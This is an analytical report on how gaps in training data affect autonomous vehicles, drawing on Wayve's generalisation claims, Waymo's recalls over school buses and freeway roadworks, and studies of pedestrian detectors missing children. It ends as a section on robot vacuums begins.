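### Wayve's figures

Wayve, a London company that licenses driving software to carmakers, has made its software's ability to drive in new countries its main selling point. It developed its model in Britain and expanded to the United States in October 2024. Wayve itself reported all the results below.

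| Move | Local data | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Britain to the United States | 500 hours, collected over eight weeks | Close to the level in Britain |
| On to Germany | None at first | 3 times the first American result |
| On to Japan | 1% of the data | 2 times better within a month |
| To a new type of vehicle | 100 hours from that vehicle | 8 times better |

UKTN (2025) describes the American result as equivalent to the British tests, while Wayve wrote that the model was "approaching" its British benchmark. The Japanese figures come from EVMagz, and those for Germany and the new vehicle come from Autonomous Vehicle International.

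Wayve publicised these gains as multiples of "performance" instead of giving figures such as the miles between takeovers before and after. A threefold gain could mean a takeover every 30 miles instead of every 10, or every 3,000 instead of every 1,000, and only the second would interest a carmaker. The results support the claim that the model adapts quickly, but they don't show how well it drives afterwards.

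The side of the road people drive on also partly explains the German result. Wayve's British model had learned to drive on the left, so it had to learn to drive on the right in the United States. It had already done so by the time it reached Germany, where people also drive on the right. Japan drives on the left, as Britain does, so both later moves were easier than the first in at least one respect. This makes the threefold improvement between the first American test and the first German one less surprising. German roads still brought new conditions, including snow and the Autobahn, and EV Magazine's *Wayve Generalizable AI* reports that German data was being added after the first test.

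Wayve also found that training on British, American and German data together improved driving in every region more than local data alone did. This is plausible if most of what the model has to learn, such as judging gaps and following bends, is the same across countries. According to the Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan, by early 2026 Wayve had driven in more than 500 cities without first tuning the model for any of them, and its training data came from over 70 countries. Many of those cities are probably in countries the data already covered, so the claim is mainly about driving on new streets under familiar rules.

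### What researchers measured

Public studies give clearer numbers, though on much smaller models. *Shifts* (Malinin, Band and colleagues, 2021) released recordings from the self-driving cars of the Russian company Yandex and tested how well models could predict where other vehicles would go in the next five seconds. The models were trained on Moscow in dry weather, and they did worse on the unfamiliar scenes in the final test, which used Tel Aviv and Ann Arbor, Michigan. The test also added rain and snow, so the drop can't be attributed to location alone. The benchmark also measured whether a model was less confident on the scenes it got wrong. A car could use such a drop in confidence to slow down or hand over control in a place it doesn't know.

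The same year, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues published *WILDS*, a collection of tests for distribution shift. In one trial, they trained a network on dashboard images from New York to recognise which kinds of object were present, such as buses, pedestrians and traffic lights. It did almost as well on images from California, so they left the trial out of their main collection. Buses look much the same in both states, and the trial tested only recognition, not driving decisions.

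Networks that plan a path have performed worse. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) studies test-time adaptation, in which a model adjusts itself to a new place as it drives, without labelled local examples. The study trained a model called SparseDrive only on the Boston part of nuScenes, a public dataset recorded in Boston and Singapore, then compared the model's planned paths with those of the human drivers in three districts of Singapore.

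| Place | Path error | After adaptation | Planned paths that collide | After adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 0.61 m | | 0.01% | |
| One-North | 1.06 m | 0.90 m | 0.45% | 0.25% |
| Queenstown | 1.08 m | 0.98 m | 0.10% | 0.06% |
| Holland Village | 1.32 m | 1.25 m | 0.51% | 0.47% |

The path error roughly doubled, and adaptation removed between 10% and 36% of the increase. Singapore drives on the left, so this is a harsher test than going from New York to California. The collision rates are based on very few events, but the gap between two districts of Singapore is still notable, and it suggests that a city may be too large an area to treat as a single location.

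Singapore's roads may be harder for any model, so the table can't show how much of the increase comes from missing data. Training the same network on data from Singapore and testing it on the same drives would separate the two effects. These tests also replay recordings, so they miss the errors that build up when a model steers the car.

Results differ between studies by as much as the effect itself. *RoCA* (2025) also moved SparseDrive from Boston to Singapore, but reported a baseline error of 0.544 m, about half the figures above, probably because the two studies trained or scored the model differently. *RoCA* then cut the error to 0.492 m and the collision rate from 0.114% to 0.096% by adding its own method to the training in Boston, without using any data from Singapore. Part of the loss abroad may therefore come from the model fitting its home city too closely.

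Other researchers use cheaper substitutes for local driving data. *CityGen* (2026) uses detailed maps to generate training images in the style of the target city, which improved detection and planning there. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) adapted a driving policy from Singapore to Boston and Pittsburgh using a single reward function and no recordings of local drivers. The adapted policy clearly outperformed the unadapted one in both cities. Tesla took a similar approach when it used a simulator for Chinese bus lanes.

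### How far a little local data goes

Location seems to matter little for recognising common objects within one country, but a good deal for choosing a path in places where people drive on the other side of the road or follow different traffic rules. Location can still have a sizeable effect within a country. DiDi's recordings differed far more between regions than between weeks, and Waymo has to deal with regional differences whenever it takes its taxis to a new American city.

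Five hundred hours at an average of 30 mph is 15,000 miles. A feature that occurs every 10 miles, such as an unfamiliar type of junction, would appear about 1,500 times, which is probably enough to learn from. A hazard that occurs once in a million miles would have a 1.5% chance of appearing. A model can therefore learn a country's everyday signs and rules from a small local dataset, but it has to learn about rare dangers from other sources.

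That works for many dangers, because a lorry stopped in fog is much the same problem in Texas and in Bavaria. It fails for dangers that are both rare and local. A kangaroo crossing a road at dusk appears in hardly any recordings from outside Australia, and a few weeks of driving around Sydney might not include one either. Tesla's two million miles of European driving would contain about two examples of a once-in-a-million-miles hazard if it occurred across the whole continent, but most likely none if it occurred only in Finland.

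## Waymo: recalls in a fleet the company owns

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, also has to learn local rules and hazards when it enters a new city. But it owns its cars, decides where they drive and can retrieve their full logs after an incident, so its data doesn't depend on customers agreeing to share recordings or on an upload trigger firing. Waymo still filed at least eight recalls between February 2024 and November 2026, more than would be expected if owner selection and missing uploads caused most failures in consumer fleets.

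| Filed | Vehicles | Incidents | Waymo's description of the fault | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | 444 | Two contacts with one towed pickup | Wrong prediction of the pickup's movement | New software |
| June 2024 | 672 | One collision with a utility pole | Low "damage score" for the pole, and no road edge on the map | New software and map |
| May 2025 | 1,212 | 16 collisions with gates, chains and similar barriers | Faulty detection or response | New software |
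| December 2025 | 3,067 | 12 citations for passing school buses | Car moved off to avoid blocking a bus | New software |
| April 2026 | 3,791 | One car on a flooded road | Car detected the water and slowed but didn't stop | Interim limits on where and when cars drive |
| June 2026 | 3,871 | 13 entries into freeway roadworks | Car missed the roadworks or gave priority to avoiding other hazards | New software and better information on closures |
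| November 2026 | 4,488 | 11 entries into closed freeway lanes | Car failed to recognise and avoid closed lanes | Freeway driving stopped, final remedy pending |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | One collision at a junction under police direction | Car didn't keep obeying an officer who was briefly out of view | New software |

The first six rows come from Waymo's filings with NHTSA. The last two come mainly from Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) and Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026). Rivers concluded that each recall appears to cover the whole fleet. In all six filings, Waymo left the field for the defect's cause blank or entered "NR", for "not reported". The faults in the table come from Waymo's descriptions of the defects.

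The number of recalls is a poor measure of how dangerous the cars are. Waymo recalled 444 vehicles over two low-speed collisions that hurt nobody, while nine Tesla crashes in poor visibility, one of them fatal, had not led to a recall by early December 2026. Recalls are also easy for Waymo because it owns the cars and has no customers to notify. In five of its eight recalls, it had updated every car before it filed.

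### Rare objects, and hazards the cars had detected

The towed pickup is the case most likely to reflect a gap in the training data. Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) that a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling the pickup backwards and at an angle, so it stuck out into the next lane. A Waymo car incorrectly predicted the pickup's motion and hit it, and a second Waymo car hit the same pickup several minutes later.

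A prediction model trained on ordinary towing would learn to expect a towed vehicle to follow the vehicle in front, as most do. Waymo called the configuration exceptionally rare. The link to missing training data is *inferred*, because a hand-written rule about towed vehicles could have failed in the same way.

The utility pole crash is a less clear case. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), Waymo listed four conditions that had to coincide: the pole stood within the road and the map showed no hard edge around it; the perception system gave it a low damage score (apparently an estimate of how much harm a collision would do); it was in the car's path; and there was nothing else nearby for the car to avoid. Too few training examples of poles in alleys could explain the low score, but a correct map would also have prevented the crash. A link to training data is *not shown*.

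The collisions with gates and chains differ from the others because Waymo had plenty of warning. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), the 16 collisions ran from December 2022 to December 2024, and Waymo had already identified such barriers as an area for improvement when NHTSA began to investigate. Waymo released the software that fixed most of the problem 23 months after the first listed collision, whereas it began updating its cars nine days after they hit the towed pickup and eight days after one hit the pole. A chain across a road is thin and hard to detect, so these collisions may owe more to the sensors or the detection threshold than to missing recordings, and the link is again *not shown*.

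An empty Waymo car detected floodwater that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove in, as Waymo acknowledged in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Miami Herald's *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars after some failed to avoid* reports that this happened in San Antonio during severe weather. More pictures of floods might have helped the car judge the depth, but the immediate fault was that it kept going after detecting the water.

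In the collision at the police-controlled junction, the car also acted correctly at first, obeying the officer's directions until something blocked its view of the officer. To handle that, software has to remember an instruction after losing sight of the person who gave it. Waymo finished updating its cars on 6 November 2026. No link to training data has been shown in this case or the flood.

### School buses

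Drivers in the United States must generally stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has extended its stop arm. In September 2025 a Waymo car in Atlanta drove past one while students were getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation the following month. Because Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, the agency thought similar incidents had very likely already happened.

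The news prompted Austin's school district to check the camera recordings from its own buses. None of its bus drivers had reported a Waymo car, according to Fox 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*, but the recordings showed repeated violations.

| City | Earlier count | Later count |
|---|---|---|
| Austin | 19 by 20 November 2025 | 24 by mid-January 2026, and another on 25 March |
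| Atlanta | 6 | 9 by January 2026 |

In one case, the Austin Independent School District recorded a car passing the bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) contains Waymo's unusually detailed explanation of a software fault. Waymo's cars had long included a feature that kept them from blocking priority vehicles, including buses. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After that, a car that had stopped for a school bus could classify itself as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and move off. The fault came from combining the new predictions with the existing feature and the existing rule about stopping.

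Waymo knew of 12 citations linked to this behaviour, issued over about seven weeks. At two million miles a week, that is one per 1.2 million miles, although police and cameras must have missed some violations. A 100,000-mile test drive would have had only about an 8% chance of producing a citation. Waymo could have found the fault more reliably by replaying its old recordings of stopped school buses with the new software, if someone had thought of that test before the release.

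The explanation probably doesn't cover every incident. Waymo deployed the August release widely in mid-September, and the first event it attributes to the fault was on 22 September, but Education Week (2026) reports that Atlanta's nine violations date back to May 2025. Waymo's engineers found the fault while analysing "increased rates" of passing school buses, which implies that some cars had passed them before the increase. In School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, an Austin official says that some of the cars had not stopped at all, whereas the recall covers cars that stopped or slowed and then moved off.

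### Whether the bus fix worked

Waymo updated all the affected cars between 5 and 17 November 2025. It gave an assurance on 5 November that updates were in place, but the Austin district recorded five violations between then and the district's letter of 20 November. Some of the cars involved may not have received the update yet. In early December the district lent Waymo a parking lot and seven buses from different manufacturers for a four-hour test. It recorded two or three more violations after the test.

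In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 vehicles because most of the incidents it had identified came after the update was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The violations continued, but the update may still have made them less frequent. The faulty release was in wide use for only about nine weeks before the fix, while the period after the fix includes most of a school year. In Austin, the count rose by about 1.5 violations a week up to 20 November and by roughly one per school week from then to mid-January. The second period had only five violations, so the difference could be chance.

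Waymo says it has received no citations involving school buses since March 2026 (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions liées*). That is encouraging, though schools were closed for part of that time.

At least one later violation had a different cause. On 12 January 2026 a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a bus and sent a remote worker the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker, in Michigan, answered no, and the car drove past the extended stop arms. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the National Transportation Safety Board, adds that five human drivers passed the same bus. The car was right to stop, so the new software may have worked and the human check failed. If Waymo used such answers to train its model, this one would also have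 been a wrong label, but there is no evidence that it did.

A link between the recalled fault and biased training data is *not shown*. Waymo documented a software change as the cause, but didn't explain whether the new predictions came from a model trained on too few school buses. The evidence is slightly stronger for the later violations. Waymo told Fox 7 Austin (*Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*) that it had worked with the district on "collaborative data collection of various light patterns and conditions". Waymo would have had less reason to do this if it already had enough recordings of those lights, so a gap in its data is a reasonable but weak inference.

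The concentration of incidents in Austin is weak evidence that the fault was local. Austin had fitted cameras to all 519 of its school buses in 2024, so violations there were much more likely to be discovered than in a district without cameras. Waymo did open to riders in Austin and Atlanta in 2025, before the violations, but the August release went to its whole fleet, and its older cities have school buses too.

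The same cameras catch a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year by all drivers in Austin, or almost 200 a week over a 36-week school year. Waymo's 1.5 a week is about 0.8% of that. It seems likely that Waymo's cars made up less than 0.8% of the traffic meeting stopped buses, since the taxi service covers only part of the city. If so, they made more illegal passes per stopped bus they met than human drivers did. Waymo could settle the question by publishing how many stopped buses its cars met and how many they passed.

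The district asked Waymo to stop driving for about eight hours on school days until it had fixed the problem. Waymo declined, according to the district's police chief in a television report quoted in Koopman's *The Waymo School Bus Problem*. The company argued that its cars injure far fewer pedestrians than human drivers do.

### Freeway roadworks

Waymo stopped driving on freeways twice in 2026. It had opened freeway rides to the public in the San Francisco Bay Area, Phoenix and Los Angeles in November 2025, according to CyberGuy's *Waymo recalls robotaxis over construction-zone risk*.

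| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six cars drive past ramp closure signs into planned roadworks in Phoenix |
| 18 May | Seven cars drive between cones into lanes with active roadworks in the Bay Area |
| 19 May | Waymo stops driving on freeways |
| 12 June | Waymo reports a recall of 3,871 vehicles to NHTSA |
| 16–29 June | Waymo updates the cars, and begins returning to freeways on 25 June |
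| 1 October–6 November | Eight more incidents in closed lanes |
| 6 November | Waymo releases an update to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes |
| 9 November | Three more cars enter lanes closed off with cones |
| 10 November | A car uses the shoulder to try to pass police who are holding back traffic |
| 11 November | California bars Waymo's driverless cars from freeways |
| 19 November | Waymo, having stopped freeway driving nationwide, files a second recall |

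NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) and The Next Web's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones* cover the events up to June. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) describes the November update from the later filing. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the autumn incidents, but California's regulator called the "recurring incursions by its vehicles into active construction zones" an imminent hazard.

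In June, Waymo said its cars sometimes failed to recognise roadworks and sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. A passenger in one of the Bay Area cars said it sped up although signs, lights and police were visible in the distance.

A shortage of training clips would explain the first fault well. The public service had been running on freeways for only five months, and a network trained on few closures might not recognise a new arrangement of cones. The second fault lies in how the software ranks dangers, and engineers may have set that ranking by hand. Part of the remedy was better information about planned closures, so that a car wouldn't have to rely on the signs alone. The link is *inferred*, and the evidence is no stronger than for Xiaomi's recall, which also followed a crash at motorway roadworks.

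The problem returned in October even though Waymo had recordings of all 13 earlier entries, and presumably of many closures that its cars had handled correctly. As with Tesla's repair at Joppa, the June update may have worked only for the layouts in those recordings. Or the autumn incidents may have had another cause, such as partly closed lanes.

Fifteen of the 24 entries also happened on only three days, and the cars on each day may have driven into the same roadworks. Seven recordings of the same row of cones add little to the first, so the 13 entries before the June recall may be worth only slightly more than three for training. The clustering also suggests that information about one car's mistake did not reach the others in time, as with the second car that hit the towed pickup.

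These failures could only happen after Waymo expanded to freeways. It is unclear whether Waymo had enough experience of closures before it carried passengers on freeways, because its filings don't include the number of closures its cars had met or the share they had handled correctly.

### Fewer injuries per mile

Despite its recalls, Waymo reports 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. The figure comes from the company's own analysis, which Fortune reported in November 2026 in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*. Waymo also claims 95% fewer serious crashes.

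Comparing Waymo's crash rate with that of human drivers requires Waymo's crash count, its mileage and a human crash rate for similar roads. The first two are easier to get than for a consumer fleet, because Waymo knows how far every car has driven and must report its injury crashes to NHTSA. The human rate is harder to estimate, but the local rates that Scanlon and colleagues calculated from police records are a much fairer baseline than the national average Tesla uses in its advertising.

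The comparison still has weaknesses. Human drivers don't report every minor injury to the police, so researchers have to estimate the missing ones, and a high estimate makes Waymo look better. The human drivers also include people who are drunk or driving old cars, so the figure doesn't show how Waymo compares with a sober driver in a new one. And Waymo can withdraw its cars from flooded roads and bad weather while other people go on driving, much as Tesla owners choose when to use FSD. This choice probably skews Waymo's results less, because its cars can't hand a difficult junction to a human driver halfway through a trip.

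Driving 270 million miles is enough to compare injury crash rates without chance seriously distorting the result, but too little to compare death rates precisely. At the American average of a little over one death per 100 million miles, human drivers would be involved in about three deaths over that distance.

The figure also doesn't capture faults that have not yet hurt anyone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that human drivers would have had 1,000 injury crashes over the same miles and Waymo had 180. If each of the 13 entries into roadworks before the June recall had a 10% chance of injuring someone, they would add 1.3 expected injury crashes, and Waymo's advantage would fall only from 82% to 81.9%. The cars can therefore be much safer than human drivers on average and still be unsafe near people repairing a freeway. The data in the analysis also ends before the autumn incidents.

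A crash near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026 belongs in the injury count. According to NTSB, a Waymo car travelling at 17 mph braked and hit a child, who had minor injuries. NHTSA opened an investigation, *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), but nothing published so far connects the crash to training data.

### Company and consumer fleets compared

Owning the cars helps Waymo find and count failures. Waymo told NHTSA about the towed pickup within four days, whereas Tesla took seven months to report the fatal crash in glare. Waymo also knows which software each car is running. It can search its logs for every earlier case of a newly discovered fault, including cases no trigger would have caught, and work out how often the fault occurs.

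The disadvantage is a much smaller fleet. Waymo passed 100 million miles in July 2025 and 270 million by June 2026, so it drove about 170 million miles in a year. Assuming Waymo keeps every recording, the earlier example of a lorry shedding its load in fog shows the effect of having a smaller fleet.

| | Tesla's customers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Miles a year | 75 billion | 170 million |
| Encounters with the hazard | 7,500 | 17 |
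| Share recorded and sent | 5% | 100% |
| Clips a year | 375 | 17 |

Even with perfect recording, Waymo gets less than a twentieth as many clips as Tesla. It would need other sources, such as simulation, for hazards this rare. For more common situations, its complete logs are probably more useful than Tesla's extra miles.

Waymo also loses the corrections that owners make at the wheel. If a driverless car wrongly decides to pass a school bus, nobody is there to brake, and the log shows only that the car followed its plan. Waymo's monitoring caught some of these events, but the Austin school district found many of its cases through cameras on the buses.

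Waymo's own decisions also shape its data. After the flood in San Antonio, it restricted its cars that same day. This protects passengers well, and a maker of customer-owned cars would find it harder to do. But when Waymo keeps its cars away from floods and off freeways, they record few floods and no closed freeway lanes. Before it can safely return to those conditions, it has to collect the recordings another way, for example with safety drivers at the wheel or on a test track.

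## Pedestrians who are rare in driving data

A company can keep its robotaxis off flooded roads, but it can't keep them away from children or people in wheelchairs. Carmakers don't publish their fleet data, so outsiders can't count how often such pedestrians appear in it. Researchers instead study public driving datasets and test publicly available detectors, which are neural networks that locate people in camera images. They have strong evidence that detectors miss children more often than adults, but much weaker evidence that this happens because the training data contains too few children.

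### Who appears in the public datasets

In *Attribute Annotation and Bias Evaluation in Visual Datasets for Autonomous Driving*, Fernández Llorca, Frau and colleagues (2023) labelled more than 90,000 people in six datasets by apparent age, sex, skin tone and means of transport. Of these datasets, only BDD100K resembles data from a consumer fleet, because private drivers recorded it with dashboard cameras on more than 50,000 trips in and around cities such as New York and San Francisco.

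| Dataset | Who filmed it | Children | Wheelchair users | Dark skin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | Research car, Germany | 2.71% | 0% | 2.06% |
| Tsinghua-Daimler | Research car, Beijing | 0.32% | 0% | 0.68% |
| CityPersons | Research car, mostly Germany | 2.34% | 0.05% | 3.06% |
| EuroCity Persons | Research car, 12 European countries | 1.32% | 0.09% | 1.94% |
| BDD100K | Private drivers, United States | 0.94% | 0.08% | 11.84% |
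| nuImages | Company cars, Boston and Singapore | 0.95% | 0.04% | 18.01% |

These shares come to roughly 1,070 children and 60 wheelchair users, based on the number of people the team set out to label in each dataset. Private drivers recorded children about as rarely as the company behind nuImages did, though in different cities.

About 18% of people in France were under 15 in 2018, as Brandao (2019) notes in *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms*. But children are often in school when research cars are filming, so the datasets may be a fair sample of who was on the street at the time, with no selection bias. Even then, the detector would have few images of children to learn from.

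The true share of children is probably higher than the table suggests. Fernández Llorca and colleagues told their annotators to label someone a child, meaning up to about 12 years old, only if it was obvious. In every dataset, the annotators marked more people as "unknown" than as children. The team also skipped anyone whose bounding box covered less than 6,000 pixels. The area of a box shrinks with the square of the distance, so a child 1.1 metres tall has to be about a third closer to the camera than a 1.7-metre adult to reach that size.

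The data include too few wheelchair users to support any conclusion about how well detectors find them. About eight come from BDD100K, and a detector that found all eight could still plausibly miss as many as 31% of wheelchair users in general. The ten or so from nuImages may include the same person more than once, because the labelling tool copied each person's labels to the other frames of the same sequence.

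*PMMA* (2026) presents a new dataset of people with mobility aids and notes that most driving datasets don't distinguish them from other pedestrians. A carmaker that labels its clips the same way would not know how many of them show wheelchair users. Clips collected while driver assistance was on may also show few pedestrians of any kind, since owners used Autopilot mostly on motorways.

### How often detectors miss children

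*Bias Behind the Wheel* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) is the largest comparison by age. The team tested eight detectors, four built for general objects and four for pedestrians, on 8,311 images from CityPersons, EuroCity Persons and BDD100K. Two annotators labelled the age of 20,115 pedestrians, including 591 children. For skin tone, the team used 3,513 existing labels from BDD100K. A pedestrian counted as missed if none of the detector's boxes overlapped the true box by more than 50%, measured as the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover.

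| Average miss rate | Adults | Children | Light skin | Dark skin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 23.8% | 43.9% | 30.2% | 29.7% |
| Daylight | 18.8% | 41.3% | 27.3% | 27.2% |
| Night | 37.7% | 63.2% | 47.2% | 44.0% |

All eight detectors missed children significantly more often than adults. The average gap was 20 percentage points, making a child about 85% more likely to go undetected. Better detectors still had a gap: Cascade RCNN, which had the lowest miss rate for adults, missed 5% of adults and 27% of children. The night-time figures for children are less certain because they are based on only 71 children.

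The average difference by skin tone was not significant in daylight or at night. This seems to conflict with an earlier study, *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection* (Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern, 2019), which produced the skin-tone labels that Li and colleagues used. Wilson and colleagues scored eight detectors by average precision, a measure that drops as misses or false alarms increase.

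| Overlap required | Light skin | Dark skin |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 92.0% | 91.4% |
| 75% | 67.1% | 55.9% |

The gap appears only under the stricter requirement because the detectors found dark-skinned pedestrians about as often as light-skinned ones but drew less accurate boxes around them. A loose box could mislead a car about how far away somebody is, but it is less dangerous than no box. The test also included only 100 dark-skinned pedestrians, and the team estimated that a single detector's score for them could be off by 17 points. A link between the scarcity of dark-skinned people in driving data and missed pedestrians has therefore not been shown.

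### Size, contrast and occlusion

Children are small as well as rare in driving data, and detectors do badly on anything that takes up few pixels. Size alone could produce the whole gap that Li and colleagues found. For example, a hypothetical detector that misses 55% of people who look small in the image and 10% of those who look large, whatever their age, would miss children more often than adults because more children look small.

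| | Look small | Look large | Overall miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 30% | 70% | 23.5% |
| Children | 75% | 25% | 43.8% |

These totals are almost the same as the measured averages, although the invented detector treats a child and an adult of the same apparent size identically. To rule out size as the full explanation, researchers would have to compare children with adults whose boxes are equally large. Li and colleagues did not make this comparison, but they showed that children and undetected pedestrians both tend to have small boxes, and they suggest size as a cause.

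A simulation gives that explanation some support. Pathiraja, Liu and Senanayake (2024), in *Fairness in Autonomous Driving*, placed one type of pedestrian at a time in a simulated town and varied the weather. Their detector did consistently worse on child-sized figures, while skin tone and gender made little difference. But the detector was as confident about the children it found close to the car as about the adults it found there. If it had failed to learn what children look like, some of the difference should have remained at close range. The simulator offered very few child figures, though, and a detector's confidence in the people it finds doesn't measure the share it misses.

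Low contrast explains less of the gap in miss rates between children and adults. Darkness raised miss rates for both groups but widened the gap only from 22 to 25 percentage points. When Li and colleagues sorted their images into three bands by contrast, the gap was about 18 points in both the highest and the lowest band.

Occlusion can't explain much of their result either, because they left out pedestrians who were more than slightly hidden. It probably matters a great deal on the road, though. In *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025) tested eight detectors on about 195,000 pedestrians from EuroCity Persons. Hiding a joint in the lower body raised the miss rate by 21 points on average, compared with 12 for the upper body and 5 for the head. A parked car's bonnet that hides an adult's legs can hide a small child up to the neck.

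Khoshkdahan and colleagues did not measure age or skin tone, but their results suggest that detectors do not always miss rare kinds of pedestrian more often than common ones. Three-quarters of the pedestrians had straight elbows, yet the detectors missed them more often than people with bent elbows. Of the three groups by direction, people seen from behind were the smallest, and the detectors missed them least often. These differences persisted when the team kept only pedestrians who looked large in the image. Some kinds of pedestrian are evidently harder to detect however many examples there are, perhaps because a person standing straight looks more like a post.

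### Experiments that changed the training

Retraining a detector can show more clearly than its existing results whether it does worse on some pedestrians because they are rare in the training data or because they are harder to detect. Wilson and colleagues tried this for skin tone by giving dark-skinned pedestrians more weight in the training loss. With three times the weight, average precision at 75% overlap rose for both light-skinned and dark-skinned pedestrians, and the gap between them narrowed from 6.3 to 5.1 points. With ten times the weight, the gap was 5.8 points. Scores varied by up to three points between repeated training runs, so the narrowing could be chance. Reweighting also adds no new people to the training set, which had only 789 pedestrians labelled as dark-skinned.

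Khoshkdahan and colleagues compared a general detector with a version trained further on CityPersons. When they counted only the detectors' most confident boxes, the extra training reduced the gap between people standing with their legs together and people in a walking posture from 12.6 to 6.8 points. But the gap between people seen from the side and from behind grew from 7.7 to 11.5 points. The overall miss rate fell, so a maker that checked only that figure would overlook the wider gap, which matters for safety because people crossing in front of a car are usually side-on.

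The clearest evidence that scarcity can cause a gap comes from face detection. In *WIDER-FAIR*, Moussi, Ronval and colleagues (2026) trained detectors with one ethnic group left out at a time. Leaving out Black people increased the disparity between groups the most, so the link is *documented* by experiment for faces. Faces close to a camera show much more detail of skin and features than a pedestrian 40 metres away, so the effect may not be the same size in driving.

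None of these experiments closed the gap for children by rebalancing the training data. Li and colleagues varied the balance between adults and children only in the test set, by randomly dropping up to 80% of the adults. That could hardly have changed the miss rates, because the detectors stayed the same. The link between the scarcity of children in driving data and their higher miss rate is *inferred*, and at least part of the gap probably comes from children's smaller size.

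If software misses children because they are small, more examples of children might still help, provided they include many small and distant ones. A sharper camera would also help, including with distant adults. Collecting enough real examples of wheelchair users may take too long. *WheelPose* (2024) describes a way to generate synthetic images of them to train software that locates a person's joints.

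### Braking tests with production cars

The public detectors are research models, and a car on sale may detect pedestrians better or worse. Kidd and Spivey (2025), in *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, tested three 2023 cars for the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). Each car approached a crosswalk at 40 km/h in the dark while an adult mannequin crossed. The researchers varied the street lighting and dressed the mannequin in black, in white, in a reflective jacket, or in black with reflective strips on its joints and limbs. The table gives the average reduction in speed before impact, with 100% meaning the car avoided the mannequin.

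| Clothing and lighting | Honda CR-V | Mazda CX-5 | Subaru Forester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, low beams, no street lighting | 0% | 30% | 100% |
| Black, high beams, no street lighting | 40% | 68% | 100% |
| Reflective jacket, low beams, bright street lighting | 0% | 62% | 100% |
| Reflective strips, low beams, any street lighting | 0% | 0% | 100% in all but one trial |

Strips like these help human drivers recognise a moving person, but the Honda and the Mazda did not slow down for the mannequin wearing them. The mannequin was adult-sized, in plain view and brighter than it would have been in black alone, so small size, occlusion and low contrast are poor explanations. Kidd and Spivey suggest that the systems detected separate bright segments instead of a human shape. That could happen if the training images included few people dressed this way, or if the reflections overwhelmed the camera.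 The Subaru's success shows that equipment already on sale can do the task. The link to missing training data is *inferred*, as the makers have not published what they trained on.

Road workers and emergency crews wear similar strips, though usually on fluorescent fabric, which Kidd and Spivey did not test. The motoring organisation AAA tested the high-visibility clothing of roadside assistance crews, and AASHTO Journal's *AAA* reports that its effect ranged from better avoidance to a complete loss of detection. Cars avoided 60% of night-time impacts in the 2025 tests, up from none in 2019, but the clothing can still prevent some braking systems from detecting a pedestrian.

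Automatic braking reduces pedestrian crashes by 27% in everyday use, according to IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025). Kidd and Spivey note that earlier research found no such benefit on unlit roads at night.

The mannequins may be part of the problem. They have to meet a common specification so that every sensor recognises them as a person, and Kidd and Spivey warn that this may encourage makers to design for the mannequin. A system designed that way would score well in tests but fail with people who look different. Varying the mannequins' clothes and sizes and putting some in wheelchairs would help.

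### Detecting a pedestrian and stopping for one

A car can also detect a pedestrian but fail to give way. In American studies, drivers yielded less often to Black pedestrians, who waited about 32% longer to cross as a result. A network trained on recordings of human driving could learn this habit the same way it could learn the rolling stop, even if the recordings included many Black pedestrians.

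Yoldas, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding*, looked for these biases in general-purpose language models, which some researchers propose using for driving decisions. They used an image-reading model, Qwen-3-VL, to describe real street scenes with a pedestrian about to cross. They checked the descriptions by hand, kept 3,157, and varied only what the text said about the pedestrian. One small model, Qwen-3, chose to stop 92% of the time when the text gave no gender, 61% when the pedestrian was female and 10% when the pedestrian was "paralysed". GPT-4o, a much larger model, almost always chose to stop.

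The results are weak evidence about cars trained on fleet data, because these models learned mostly from text and a car's cameras don't supply a sentence about somebody's disability. But a carmaker could adapt the method by replaying one crossing in a simulator with different pedestrians, keeping their size, position and movement the same, and comparing how often the car gives way to each.

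## Robot vacuums and thermostats: data from volunteers' homes

Unlike pedestrians recorded by a passing car, people can refuse to have a camera in their home, so makers of home devices depend on households that agree to take part. Those households also control much of what the device records. How robot vacuum companies recruited them is fairly well known, but there is much less evidence that the recruitment caused failures elsewhere.

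### iRobot's testers

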